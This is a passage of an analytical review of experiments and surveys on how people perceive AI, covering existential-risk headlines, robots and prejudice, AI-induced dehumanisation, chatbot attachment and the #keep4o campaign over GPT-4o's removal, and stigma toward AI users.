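Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 people from the United States and 1,500 from the UK in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group saw five headlines with opening lines about AI threatening humanity's existence, a second saw five about its immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes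 and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing similar.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely different outcomes were and how much they would matter. Compared with no headlines, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

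The table shows how the existential headlines changed those ratings. The adjusted P-values correct for testing many hypotheses, and researchers usually call a result significant only if its P-value is below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms, from Hoes and Gilardi | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
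| Capability, scale of 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. This result was not quite significant after the correction, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. All the other changes were increases, though only one was clearly significant. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

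The researchers don't seem to have been biased towards warnings of extinction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* accepts the finding but objects to Hoes calling these fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced it.

However, the experiments measured distraction only in people's opinions. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so extinction risk could still crowd out AI bias there even if every voter cared about both. Hoes cautiously says in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

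A warning that doesn't distract people may still fail to move them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public mobilisation, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. They tested messages on 1,063 people, but several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, and greater concern does not necessarily lead to action.

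### Effects that build up over years

Critics of human-like language mostly worry about a habit that spreads through the media over years, but none of these experiments lasted more than one session. Almost 89 per cent of the people in the reading experiment had already used a chatbot. They had probably also read many times that AI "thinks" and "learns", so reading one packet in plain language was unlikely to undo the effect. If such language had already changed people's views, both groups would have started with those views, and the experiment would still have found no difference.

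A news site could test this better by randomly assigning subscribers to receive its AI stories with or without human-like language for a year, and asking them all the same questions every few months. Even that experiment would miss part of the effect if readers picked up human-like phrases from friends who were getting the other version. The recent shift towards more human-like metaphors for AI doesn't show whether such language changes opinion either, because people were hearing about AI from many sources at once.

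The effects of warnings might also fade. Participants in the Doomsday group gave their opinions right after reading, while the blackmail story was fresh in their minds, and the researchers did not ask them again later. They were also paid to read carefully and had to pass a test on each article, whereas someone who sees a headline about AI on a phone may forget it within a minute.

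## Whether AI as an outsider brings people together

Karl worries about both the chatbot and cheaper translators abroad. If the chatbot takes work from him and the translators abroad, he might see them as allies or competitors, depending partly on whom he counts as "us".

### A larger "we"

The common in-group identity model describes how people can redraw that boundary. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport observed that everyone belongs to groups of different sizes, from a family to the whole human species. Samuel Gaertner and colleagues later built the model on this idea. The model implies that Karl might resent a Polish translator as a foreigner but think better of her as a fellow human.

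Jackson and colleagues cite several studies that support the model. In one, university roommates from different ethnic groups were more likely to become friends if they saw themselves as sharing a common human identity. Other researchers found that people who identify with humanity as a whole tend to be less ethnocentric, though the correlation doesn't show which causes which.

People rarely have a reason to think of themselves as human, and Jackson and colleagues expect robots to provide one. On their account, robots can do this without threatening anyone, as long as they are so different from people that the differences among people look small.

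### Robots and prejudice

Jackson and colleagues tested the idea in six studies. They report 3,312 participants in total, but the samples they describe add up to 3,022.

In the first study, 181 people rated how anxious they felt about robots, immigrants and people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation. Those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less anxious about the human groups (a correlation of −0.18), less likely to refuse to live near them (−0.16) and less hostile to immigrants (−0.25). The pattern mostly remained after the researchers adjusted for conservatism, age and gender. Politics was a plausible explanation because Donald Trump had warned about immigration while Barack Obama had warned about automation, and the historian Jill Lepore had observed that people tend to fear either immigrants or robots but seldom both.

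Part of the correlation in those adjusted analyses may come from the adjustment itself. The researchers subtracted each person's average answer from their individual answers, because some people give high ratings to everything. If someone answered only two questions, with a 6 for robots and a 2 for immigrants, the average would be 4 and the adjusted scores would be +2 and −2. Any two answers would give adjusted scores that are equal and opposite. The effect is weaker with more questions, but it still favours the negative correlation that the researchers had predicted.

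The second study was an experiment with 323 people. Half read an article called "Robots: Here to Stay?", about robots taking more and more human jobs. The others read "Robots: Just a Fad?", which claimed that robots would never be able to do most jobs. People who read the first article felt anxious about fewer human groups (d = 0.22, p = 0.044) and objected to fewer groups as neighbours (d = 0.22, p = 0.048). They were also less hostile to immigrants, but that difference was not significant (d = 0.19, p = 0.09).

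If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, d = 0.22 means that about 59 per cent of the people who read about advancing robots were less prejudiced than the average for those who read that robots were a fad. With no effect, it would be 50 per cent. The real scores were coarser than a bell curve because a research assistant's error had replaced the seven-point anxiety scale with a yes-or-no choice. Out of four groups, people who read that robots were a fad named an average of 0.68. Those who read about advancing robots named an average of 0.48, so at least half of them must have named none.

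Both significant p-values are close to the usual limit of 0.05, and the researchers did not correct for testing three measures. They also excluded 75 people for wrong answers about what the articles had claimed. Since these people had already read one of the articles, excluding them could have made the two groups differ in other ways. Nobody read a neutral article, so the difference may be because reading about advancing robots made people more tolerant or because reading that robots were a fad made them less tolerant.

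The preregistered third study did not use the articles. The researchers asked 599 people how they would feel about members of four out-groups in roles such as a child's spouse, a surgeon or a military commander. Half also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for each role, and they rated the human groups 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Jackson and colleagues interpret this as a fall in prejudice, but it may also reflect how people use a scale. Someone who gives a robot son-in-law 20 points may decide that an immigrant should get at least 60, without feeling any differently about immigrants.

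### The wage game

The fourth study, also preregistered, measured how people divided imaginary money. Each of 729 participants acted as treasurer of a future community and had $3,000 to give out in bonuses. They saw photos of 30 members, with jobs such as teacher, engineer or translator, and could give each one up to $200. An equal split would have been $100 each. In one version, the members were 10 White, 10 Black and 10 Asian people. The other version added 10 robots, which lived and worked alongside the humans with roughly equal status, and participants gave bonuses to a random 30 of the 40 members.

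| Average shortfall compared with White workers, from Jackson and colleagues | Humans only | Humans and robots | P for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black workers, all participants | $4.67 | $1.29 | 0.02 |
| Asian workers, all participants | $2.58 | $1.18 | 0.32 |
| Black and Asian workers, White participants only | $4.37 | $1.50 | 0.04 |

The presence of robots reduced the gap for Black workers by about $3.40, on an average bonus of around $100. The change for Asian workers could easily be due to chance. The researchers added the analysis in the last row after finding that 185 participants were not White, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

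This is the most persuasive of the first four studies. Participants weren't asked about prejudice, so they had less reason to guess what the researchers wanted, and each person saw many faces. But the money was imaginary, so being fair cost participants nothing, and the robots were colleagues that hadn't taken anyone's job.

### Whether panhumanism is the link

If the model is right, robots should reduce prejudice by making people feel closer to humanity as a whole. In the fifth study, 583 people wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce, their breakfast, or a time when they had felt very anxious. They then put each of 12 groups, such as Muslims, immigrants and right-wing extremists, either in a box with themselves or in a separate box. The number of groups in their own box was the measure of panhumanism.

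People who wrote about robots put one more group in their own box than the others did. Each extra group went with 0.12 points less anxiety about out-groups on a seven-point scale, so the indirect effect through panhumanism was

1.00 × (−0.12) = −0.12.

Yet people who wrote about robots were no less prejudiced overall than the others on any of the three measures. Jackson and colleagues suggest that sorting groups into boxes distracted people from the essay, or that the result was a fluke. The sorting task also may not measure a cause separate from tolerance itself, because someone who puts Muslims and immigrants in the same box as herself has already shown some tolerance towards them.

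The sixth study used a simpler measure of panhumanism, in which people chose how far a circle for "you" overlapped with one for "humanity". The researchers recruited 607 Americans, including many Black and Hispanic participants. Half read that robots might soon marry people, take jobs and run for office, and were told to consider how they would then feel about other humans. This group scored 0.65 points higher on panhumanism than the control group and rated out-groups 5.19 points higher on a 100-point scale. The results were similar for White, Black and Hispanic participants. But telling people to think about other humans comes close to telling them the hypothesis.

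Each point of panhumanism went with 3.16 points more favour towards out-groups, so the indirect effect was

0.65 × 3.16 = 2.05,

or about 40 per cent of the total. Jackson and colleagues write that panhumanism "fully mediated" the effect because the remaining 3.14 points were not quite significant (p = 0.07). That remainder is larger than the part they explained. As with the financial adviser, the researchers also randomised only the first step, so people who already liked out-groups may simply have felt closer to humanity.

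Jackson and colleagues pooled their studies and estimated an effect of d = 0.26, with no significant variation between studies. The pooled estimate is more reliable than any single result, but all the data come from one team, and pooling can't correct a flaw that several experiments share. Reminding people of robots therefore probably makes them slightly more tolerant for a short time, at least in their questionnaire answers, but the evidence that panhumanism is the reason is weaker.

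### Experience with AI and the word "we"

The experiments by Jackson and colleagues lasted minutes, whereas many people now encounter AI every day. In *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, Wang and Peng (2023) developed a questionnaire about people's experience with AI and found that people with more experience identified more strongly with humankind. One would expect this if AI were becoming an out-group. But people who use AI a lot may also have studied longer, travelled more or worked with foreigners, any of which could make them feel closer to humanity. The correlation is also with experience of AI rather than fear of it, and Ines, for example, has more experience than most people and considers the chatbot a friend.

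Group identity could also increase fear of AI. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025) reports that people see AI as more threatening when the wording is "we" rather than "I". One possible reason is that "we" brings more people's jobs and futures to mind. If so, someone who already thinks of humanity as "us" may worry more about AI, and a correlation between worry and panhumanism wouldn't show that AI had brought people together.

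### Automation and hostility to immigrants

Research on people's working lives, however, mostly suggests that the threat of automation divides people. Jackson and colleagues cite studies in which reminders of automation made people feel less secure and more threatened by immigrants and foreign workers. In *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024) cite Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, who found that people who felt threatened by automation were more in favour of restricting immigration and discriminated more against immigrants. They also cite research by Wu in which the threat of automation increased support for restricting foreign goods.

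Jackson and colleagues report a similar pattern in their own data from 37 countries over 42 years. Explicit prejudice increased more in the countries that automated fastest, and rising unemployment partly explained the connection. Countries that automate quickly differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that robots caused the increase. But the data cover decades of real job losses, which a two-page article about robots can't reproduce.

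### Robot threat and helping

Xu and colleagues examined whether people who feel threatened by robots become less willing to help each other. In a large European survey from 2017, people who saw robots as more of a threat tended to live in countries where people gave less to charity and volunteered less. This doesn't show that the people who felt threatened were themselves less generous. In a 2012 survey, 26,751 people in 27 European countries answered questions about both robots and humanitarian aid. Those who felt more threatened by robots supported aid slightly less (a correlation of −0.15), and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for country, education and social class. In a questionnaire study of 148 people, those who felt more threatened also tended to report a weaker general wish to help others.

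The other five studies were experiments. In the first, people watched videos of skilful or clumsy robots. In the second and fifth, they wrote about robots as a threat or as helpers. The third and fourth used news articles. The table shows how willing participants were to help, on seven-point scales, with d calculated from the published results.

| Experiment, from Xu and colleagues | Participants | More threatening robots | Less threatening robots | d | P |
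|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 270 | 5.20 | 5.44 | −0.28 | 0.023 |
| Essays | 270 | 4.86 | 5.11 | −0.28 | 0.023 |
| Articles, helping an out-group member | 200 | 3.76 | 4.26 | −0.29 | 0.007 |
| Articles, helping anyone | 270 | 5.60 | 5.79 | −0.26 | 0.029 |
| Essays, letter to a child in need | 161 | 41 per cent shorter | | −0.32 | 0.043 |

These effects are about as large as those in the studies by Jackson and colleagues, but in the opposite direction. The experiments also have some of the same weaknesses. Most of the p-values are not far below 0.05. None of the experiments had a neutral control group, so writing about helpful robots may have made people more generous, rather than writing about threats making them less so.

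Only the last experiment measured what people did. Students wrote an encouraging letter to poor children, and those who had just written about the threat of robots wrote shorter letters. The lengths varied widely, so a few very long letters may have affected the result. Xu and colleagues report an effect size of 0.25, which would mean that the earlier writing task explained a quarter of the variation in length, but their other figures imply about 0.025.

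Xu and colleagues modelled the articles in their out-group experiment on the second study by Jackson and colleagues, so the two experiments are closely alike. The articles were titled "Robots: Replacing Human Labor?" and "Robots: Just a Passing Fad?". Participants who thought of an outsider were less willing to help after reading the first, more threatening article, which is the opposite of what would be expected if the threat made people include outsiders in a larger "we". Another 200 participants thought of a member of their own group, and the articles made no difference to their willingness to help.

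Xu and colleagues also measured panhumanism in their first essay experiment, using overlapping circles like those in the American study, but it did not explain the effect on helping. People who wrote about threatening robots became more anxious about humanity's future, and more anxious people were less willing to help. Worrying about humanity as a whole apparently doesn't make people kinder to individual people. But the researchers did not randomise anxiety either, so it may accompany the effect without causing it.

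They offer two reasons why a shared danger might fail to unite people. When people believe jobs are scarce, they look for someone to blame. When a danger will hurt some people much more than others, people don't feel that they face it together. Karl is about to lose his contracts while Ines is getting more done, so telling them that AI threatens humanity may not make them feel like allies.

### Machines that seem to feel

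A human-like machine could also lower people's opinion of human beings. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, explain this by distinguishing assimilation from contrast. If people see an example as typical of a category, their judgement of the category moves towards the example (assimilation). For instance, thinking about one corrupt politician makes people trust politicians in general less. If the example is too extreme to belong to the category, people use it as a standard of comparison and their judgement of the category moves away from it (contrast).

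People usually think a machine has less of a mind than a human. If a machine seems human enough to influence how people think of humans, assimilation should therefore make humans seem more like machines. Kim and McGill tested this in five preregistered studies with participants from Prolific.

In the first study, 195 people watched the robot Atlas either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also more willing to support poor treatment of workers, such as replacing their meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule rooms (d = 0.38).

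The second study, with 451 people, gives the clearest evidence of when machines make humans seem less human. The researchers again showed Atlas dancing or doing parkour, but told half the participants that it also had infrared, X-ray and thermal vision. To measure dehumanisation, they asked whether people in general were, for example, "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Among participants who weren't told about the extra vision, those who saw Atlas dance dehumanised others more than those who saw parkour (3.32 against 2.99 on a seven-point scale). Among those who were told, the people who saw it dance dehumanised others less (2.83 against 3.16).

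The third study compared the effects of different AI abilities on 651 people. Those who read about an AI therapist that responded to emotions dehumanised others slightly more than those who read about a medical diagnosis program (d = 0.17) or a program that summarised surveys (d = 0.21). The diagnosis program seemed clever but incapable of feeling, and reading about it had no significant effect compared with reading about the survey program. If the same is true of the agency's chatbot, its questions about Ines's weekend might make her think less of people, although its skill with contracts won't.

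The last two studies involved real rewards. In one, 280 people read either that AI was good at understanding emotions or that it was bad at it. Those who read that it was good rated an average person at 78 on a scale from 0 (a mindless object) to 100 (a mature human), compared with 83 in the other group. Everyone then read about harsh working conditions at Amazon and chose a gift card to receive if they won a draw. An Amazon card was chosen by 65 per cent of those who had read that AI was good at understanding emotions and 52 per cent of the others. In the final study, 331 people could donate a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff. About 37 per cent donated after reading about an emotionally capable virtual assistant, compared with 50 per cent after reading about one that summarised customers' details.

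Gaps of 13 percentage points are large for such a small change in wording. Kim and McGill conclude that people treated workers worse because they saw them as less human, but in their analysis this explains only a small part of the effect. In the gift card study, the estimated effect through dehumanisation was 0.04, compared with a total effect of 0.51 on the same scale. An enthusiastic article about AI may also have made a technology company more appealing. Participants' choices are good evidence that emotionally capable machines can affect how people treat workers, but weaker evidence that dehumanisation is the main reason.

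### Contrast and competition

Kim and McGill's results fit those of Jackson and colleagues better than they first appear to. Both teams expect people to value other humans more when a machine seems clearly different from humans. A robot with X-ray vision makes that difference obvious, and a robot on a list of possible sons-in-law may do so too, but a machine that dances or offers sympathy makes it less obvious. Many chatbots now have a friendly, sympathetic manner, like the virtual therapist, so on this evidence they are less likely to unite people than a machine that is plainly a machine. However, Kim and McGill suggest that a robot that closely resembles a human could threaten human identity and so make people more eager to affirm the humanity of others.

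This distinction doesn't explain the conflict with the findings of Xu and colleagues, who mostly studied robots as rivals for work. Jackson and colleagues propose that people unite when they picture robots as a distinct group, such as humanoids in a factory, but compete when they see automation as just an economic change, such as self-checkout machines in a supermarket. They add that people who lose work without knowing that machines took it may blame immigrants. Unlike Karl, who knows where his contracts went, someone whose employer quietly stops hiring may never find out that machines are the reason.

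The proposal is plausible, and it could explain why prejudice rose in fast-automating countries but fell in experiments that drew attention to robots. But in the out-group experiment by Xu and colleagues, participants were told explicitly that robots would take jobs and still became less willing to help outsiders, so knowing that robots are the rival doesn't seem to be enough to bring people together.

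Xu and colleagues suggest that Jackson's team only made people think about robots, whereas their own experiments made robots threatening. That can't explain the difference between the two pairs of articles, since both teams described robots taking human jobs. The difference in what they measured may matter more. Jackson's team asked which kinds of people made participants anxious, while Xu's team asked participants whether they would help a particular outsider they had named, whom they may have disliked. A person can become more relaxed about immigrants in general but less willing to help a disagreeable neighbour. The two teams also worked in different countries. With effects this small and p-values this close to 0.05, one of the results may also be due to chance.

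### Tolerance and joint action

Robots might reduce prejudice without leading people to cooperate on AI policy. Jackson and colleagues measured whom people feared, whom they would accept as a neighbour or a doctor, and how they divided imaginary money. They did not ask anyone to support a law, give up a benefit or join a campaign with members of another group.

People who feel equally close to humanity can still want different things from AI. Karl might want strict limits on chatbots everywhere, while a Polish translator wants those limits in Germany but not in Poland, where her agency uses a chatbot. An agreement would also depend on each expecting the other to keep it, as in the stag hunt, and feeling close to humanity doesn't guarantee that. Governments negotiating over AI face a harder version of this problem because each must also satisfy its own voters.

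## Attachment to AI systems and hostility towards their users

AI can unite people only if they see it as an outsider, and Ines doesn't. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people perceive AI systems as an out-group, but that is a general tendency. Some users may see a particular chatbot as part of their own group and some humans as outsiders.

### A robot called Armin

Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2012), in *Social categorization of social robots*, tested whether labelling a robot as a member of people's in-group leads them to treat it as one. They showed 78 German students identical pictures of a humanoid robot, as Jarrett (2012) describes in *Robot prejudice*. Half read that it was called Armin, a German name, and came from Germany. The others read that it was called Arman, a Turkish name, and came from a Turkish university. The students who read about Armin rated the robot as warmer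 and better designed, felt closer to it and were more willing to live with it. They also thought it had more of a mind.

Some students may have trusted German engineering more, although that would explain the rating for design better than the rating for mind. Jarrett also points out that the researchers did not measure prejudice against Turkish people. The students may have transferred an existing dislike of Turkish people to the robot, rather than favouring Armin because it belonged to their own group.

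An earlier experiment, *Minimal group* (Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues, 2011), avoided this problem by using minimal groups, which have no history or reputation. It assigned the humanoid robot NAO to either the participant's own group or the other one. When NAO was in their group, people liked it more, saw it as more human-like and were more willing to interact with robots in general. The experiment had only 45 participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

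In most of the experiments on trust and threat, researchers made a machine more human-like and measured how people responded. In this experiment they changed only the robot's group, and people saw it as more human when it belonged to their own. Attachment and anthropomorphism could therefore reinforce each other. But the German students didn't treat the robot as part of a "we" that included everyone. They accepted Armin more readily than Arman, applying to robots a distinction they already made between people.

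### Heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika

*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Survey participants had all used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. ChatGPT users mostly treated their chatbot as an assistant and Replika users mostly treated theirs as a friend, but both groups often used it as an adviser.

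The table shows how far apart the two groups were. A positive d means that Replika users scored higher.

| Measure, from Manoli and colleagues | d |
|---|---|
| Love for the chatbot | 1.31 |
| Affective trust in the chatbot | 1.20 |
| Mind perceived in the chatbot | 1.19 |
| Cognitive trust in the chatbot | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Belief that humans and AIs should live and work together | 1.16 |
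| Support for treating AIs morally | 0.81 |
| Caution about AI | −0.45 |
| Perceived threat from AI | −0.26 (not significant) |

Replika users felt much closer to their chatbot than ChatGPT users did, but did not consider its advice more reliable. The difference in perceived threat between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance. Within each group, however, people who felt more connected to their chatbot found AI in general less threatening, with correlations of −0.25 for ChatGPT and −0.32 for Replika after adjusting for general attitudes to AI and the tendency to anthropomorphise. One would expect this if people stop seeing a chatbot as an outsider once they feel close to it. But people who aren't afraid of AI may also find it easier to get close to a chatbot, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

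In the interviews, even users with deep feelings for their chatbots often denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities, a pattern that Manoli and colleagues call bounded personhood. In the survey, 27.7 per cent of Replika users and 8.9 per cent of ChatGPT users said that some AI was already sentient. Most Replika users therefore loved or respected a chatbot that they did not firmly believe could feel.

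### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some users organised to defend a particular model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Many protested online under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying customers could keep GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

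On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day and that newer models now offered more of the warmth people had missed. Users sent thousands of messages about GPT-4o to a live podcast on which Altman was a guest, and some tried to build their own copies of it. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that others planned street protests at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. More than 21,000 people signed a petition, according to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026), but OpenAI still removed the model.

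Attachment was only one of the motives expressed in the posts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6 per cent did both. One business owner called the sudden loss a huge blow, a complaint that doesn't require believing the model has feelings.

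In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort 61,846 posts by the reasons people gave. The posts covered the whole campaign, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a relationship with the model, 31 per cent mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 29 per cent mentioned users' rights, such as having a choice. A post could count towards two of these categories.

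Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. This is plausible, since users who miss a friend and users who miss a tool can both demand the right to choose. But Lai's evidence is only that words about lost choice and words about rights tended to appear in the same posts, which can't show what caused the protest. Lai acknowledges this in the methods section, although he calls the loss of choice "a key catalyst" in the abstract.

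Some campaigners saw OpenAI, rather than AI, as the opposing side. In one post that Lai reproduces, a user asks people not to hate GPT-5 because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy." In another, a user thanks the company for bringing GPT-4o back and writes, "We are a family. We all want to live." These users put both models on their own side and a company run by humans on the other. Remarks from OpenAI staff may have strengthened this view. Wu quotes a member of the company's technical staff who wrote in November 2025 that he hoped GPT-4o "dies soon".

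### How many people the campaign spoke for

In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement describes itself as a global coalition. Wu found posts in 38 languages, but they came from only 6,270 accounts, which posted about ten times each on average. The posts Lai collected came from 381 accounts. Both researchers searched for the campaign's hashtag, so they mostly found its supporters and missed people who lost access to the model and said nothing about it.

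OpenAI's figure of 0.1 per cent, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates amounted to about 100,000 people a day, is a share of all ChatGPT users. By then most of them could not choose GPT-4o because they didn't pay, so the share among those who could must have been higher.

Attachment to chatbots in general is probably more common than attachment to this model, but its extent depends on how researchers count it. In a survey of chatbot users reported in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Of the others, 46.8 per cent still used words related to companionship when they described their relationship with the chatbot. Adding them to the first group gives

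11.8 + (88.2 × 0.468) = 53.1 per cent,

so companion users could be about an eighth of the sample or more than half of it. The higher figure probably includes many people who would use a friendly word for a chatbot but never campaign for one.

The Replika users in the survey by Manoli and colleagues are even less representative. The researchers recruited them partly from online groups for fans of the app, and only heavy users could take part. Such samples are useful for learning why people become attached to an AI system and what they do when they lose it, but not for estimating how common either is. A politician therefore couldn't use the survey or the hashtag to find out whether voters would defend a chatbot.

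A small group can still have a disproportionate effect. In August 2025, OpenAI changed its plans within days, and later said it had listened to "a subset" of its paying customers. Most other users probably had no strong opinion, so the company risked little by giving in. According to Small, by February 2026 it was facing several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o. These may have made the model more expensive to keep.

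### People who ask AI for advice

People can come to see users of AI as outsiders too. *Extended artificial intelligence aversion* (Dang and Liu, 2024) reports eight preregistered studies with 2,317 participants in total. Participants read about someone who sought advice from either an AI or a human expert, then rated that person's character. They consistently gave the AI user lower scores on traits that the researchers associate with being human.

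The studies used different situations, and the online supplement, *Extended AI Aversion*, describes three. In one, a man called Zhang wants advice on a wedding present and asks either ChatGPT or a wedding expert. In another, he is a student who needs reading material and asks either ChatGPT or a professor. In the third, either an algorithm or a doctor diagnoses his itchy skin and sore knees. The table gives the effect as d, converted from the published F statistics as for the Corion experiments.

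| Situation, from Dang and Liu | Participants | Humanness of AI user | Humanness of person who asked an expert | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding present | 250 | 5.39 | 6.03 | −0.82 |
| Student essay | 300 | 5.32 | 5.75 | −0.53 |
| Medical diagnosis | 297 | 5.56 | 5.72 | −0.29 |

The effect was large for the wedding present and small for the diagnosis. Choosing a present is personal, and someone who consults an expert about it has evidently made an effort. Participants may have thought less of Zhang for making less effort, whatever they thought of AI. In a separate study of the same situation, Dang and Liu found that people considered asking ChatGPT less appropriate, and that this judgement explained part of the effect.

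"Denying humanness" is also a strong term for what the researchers measured. One of their two scores, for "human nature", rose if participants called Zhang friendly, sociable or trusting and fell if they called him impatient, impulsive or jealous. But jealousy is a very human failing that machines don't have. Someone who found Zhang a bit unpleasant would give him a low score without thinking of him as less human. Kim and McGill's questions about whether people seem like robots measured dehumanisation more directly.

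In another study, about 200 people wrote short essays about a manager who used either an algorithm or a recruitment specialist to assess job applicants. They used fewer words related to competence for the manager who used the algorithm, but about as many related to warmth. Their use of these words was not clearly related to their ratings of his human traits. The essays and the ratings therefore seem to measure different things, though the manager who used the algorithm did worse on both.

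Dang and Liu's own explanation is that people feel less similar to someone who asks an AI. In the wedding study, participants rated their similarity to Zhang about 1.46 points lower when he asked ChatGPT. (This is twice the published coefficient of −0.73, because Dang and Liu apparently coded the two groups as −1 and 1.) Each point of similarity went with 0.29 points more of "human nature", so the indirect effect was

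−1.46 × 0.29 = −0.42,

or about half of the total difference of 0.79 points in "human nature".

The gap in similarity was about four times as large among people who strongly disliked AI as among those who disliked it weakly. This suggests that a dislike of AI can extend to the people who use it. But the similarity questions were about whether participants would seek advice in the same way, so they measured a shared habit more than a shared identity. If the gap reflects habit, it should shrink as more people use chatbots themselves.

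Participants were also less willing to help the student who had used ChatGPT (4.73 against 5.17 on a seven-point scale). They were no less willing to help the patient with an AI diagnosis (5.31 against 5.24). Dang and Liu nevertheless conclude that denying the patient's human nature made people less willing to help him. Their analysis did find a small negative indirect effect through "human nature", but participants' overall willingness to help him was not reduced.

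People thought better of AI users if they had read that ChatGPT understood emotions as well as a human does. Kim and McGill found that similar claims about AI made people think less of humans in general. The two results are compatible. If an AI seems more like a person, asking it for advice seems more like asking a person, so people think better of the user. The AI's similarity to people may also make being human seem less special, which lowers people's opinion of humans in general.

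### Insults and embarrassment

People who use AI also meet disapproval outside the laboratory. Manoli and colleagues cite research in which Replika users hesitated to tell others about their AI relationships and met negative reactions when people found out. At work and in education, others may call ChatGPT users lazy or dishonest. Karl might see Ines as a cheat because of the contracts, or as a sad case because of the evening chats.

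Such disapproval could lead users to think of themselves as a group. People who are embarrassed to mention a chatbot to their friends may look for others like them online, where the #keep4o campaign also grew. However, the interviews and posts don't show whether users became attached to chatbots before or after they met disapproval.

In 2025, people on social media also argued over "clanker", a viral insult for robots and AI. The word is poor evidence of hostility between people, because people aim it at machines and many of those who repeat it may just find it funny. It would be better evidence if researchers found that people who use it think less of Ines, or that she takes it as an insult to herself.

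### Whether AI welfare could divide people

A dispute about whether AI systems can suffer could turn such disapproval into a moral conflict. There is no agreed test for sentience, so neither side could prove the other wrong. If Ines came to believe her chatbot could suffer, she would see deleting it as cruel. Karl, who thinks of it as software, would see her as putting a product before people who had lost their jobs. Each would then have a moral reason to oppose the other, as well as any difference in interests.

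There is some evidence of such a split. Replika users were about three times as likely as ChatGPT users to say that sentient AI already exists, and they more strongly supported treating AIs morally and granting them rights (d = 0.62 for rights). In the AIMS survey, the public also disagreed about whether sentient AI exists. Most people agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but far fewer wanted to give them legal rights. Agreement may last only until the principle requires people to give something up.

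Other findings suggest that the two sides haven't formed yet. More than a third of Americans in that survey were unsure whether sentient AI existed, so many people have no firm position to defend. Replika and ChatGPT users had similar political views, so this disagreement did not follow an existing political one, at least in that small sample. More than half of each group thought that AI would become sentient, and the median estimate in both was ten years. The #keep4o campaign, the most visible defence of a model so far, often argued from users' rights rather than the model's. But Wu had no separate category for appeals to the model's own interests, so the counts can't show how often people made them.

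People with opposite concerns can support the same policy. Someone who fears sentient AI may want to ban its development, and so may someone who wants to spare it from suffering. Manoli and colleagues treated support for such a ban as a sign of moral concern for AI, but in public debate it can just as easily be a sign of fear. If a company built a sentient system anyway, the two supporters would disagree about whether to switch it off.

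## What surveys show about fear of powerful AI

Opinion polls are better suited to measuring how many people in a country fear AI. The #keep4o posts and the experiments on threat can't show this, because the posts came from a few thousand accounts and many of the experiments used only a few hundred volunteers. American pollsters ran at least seven polls that covered the subject in September and October 2026.

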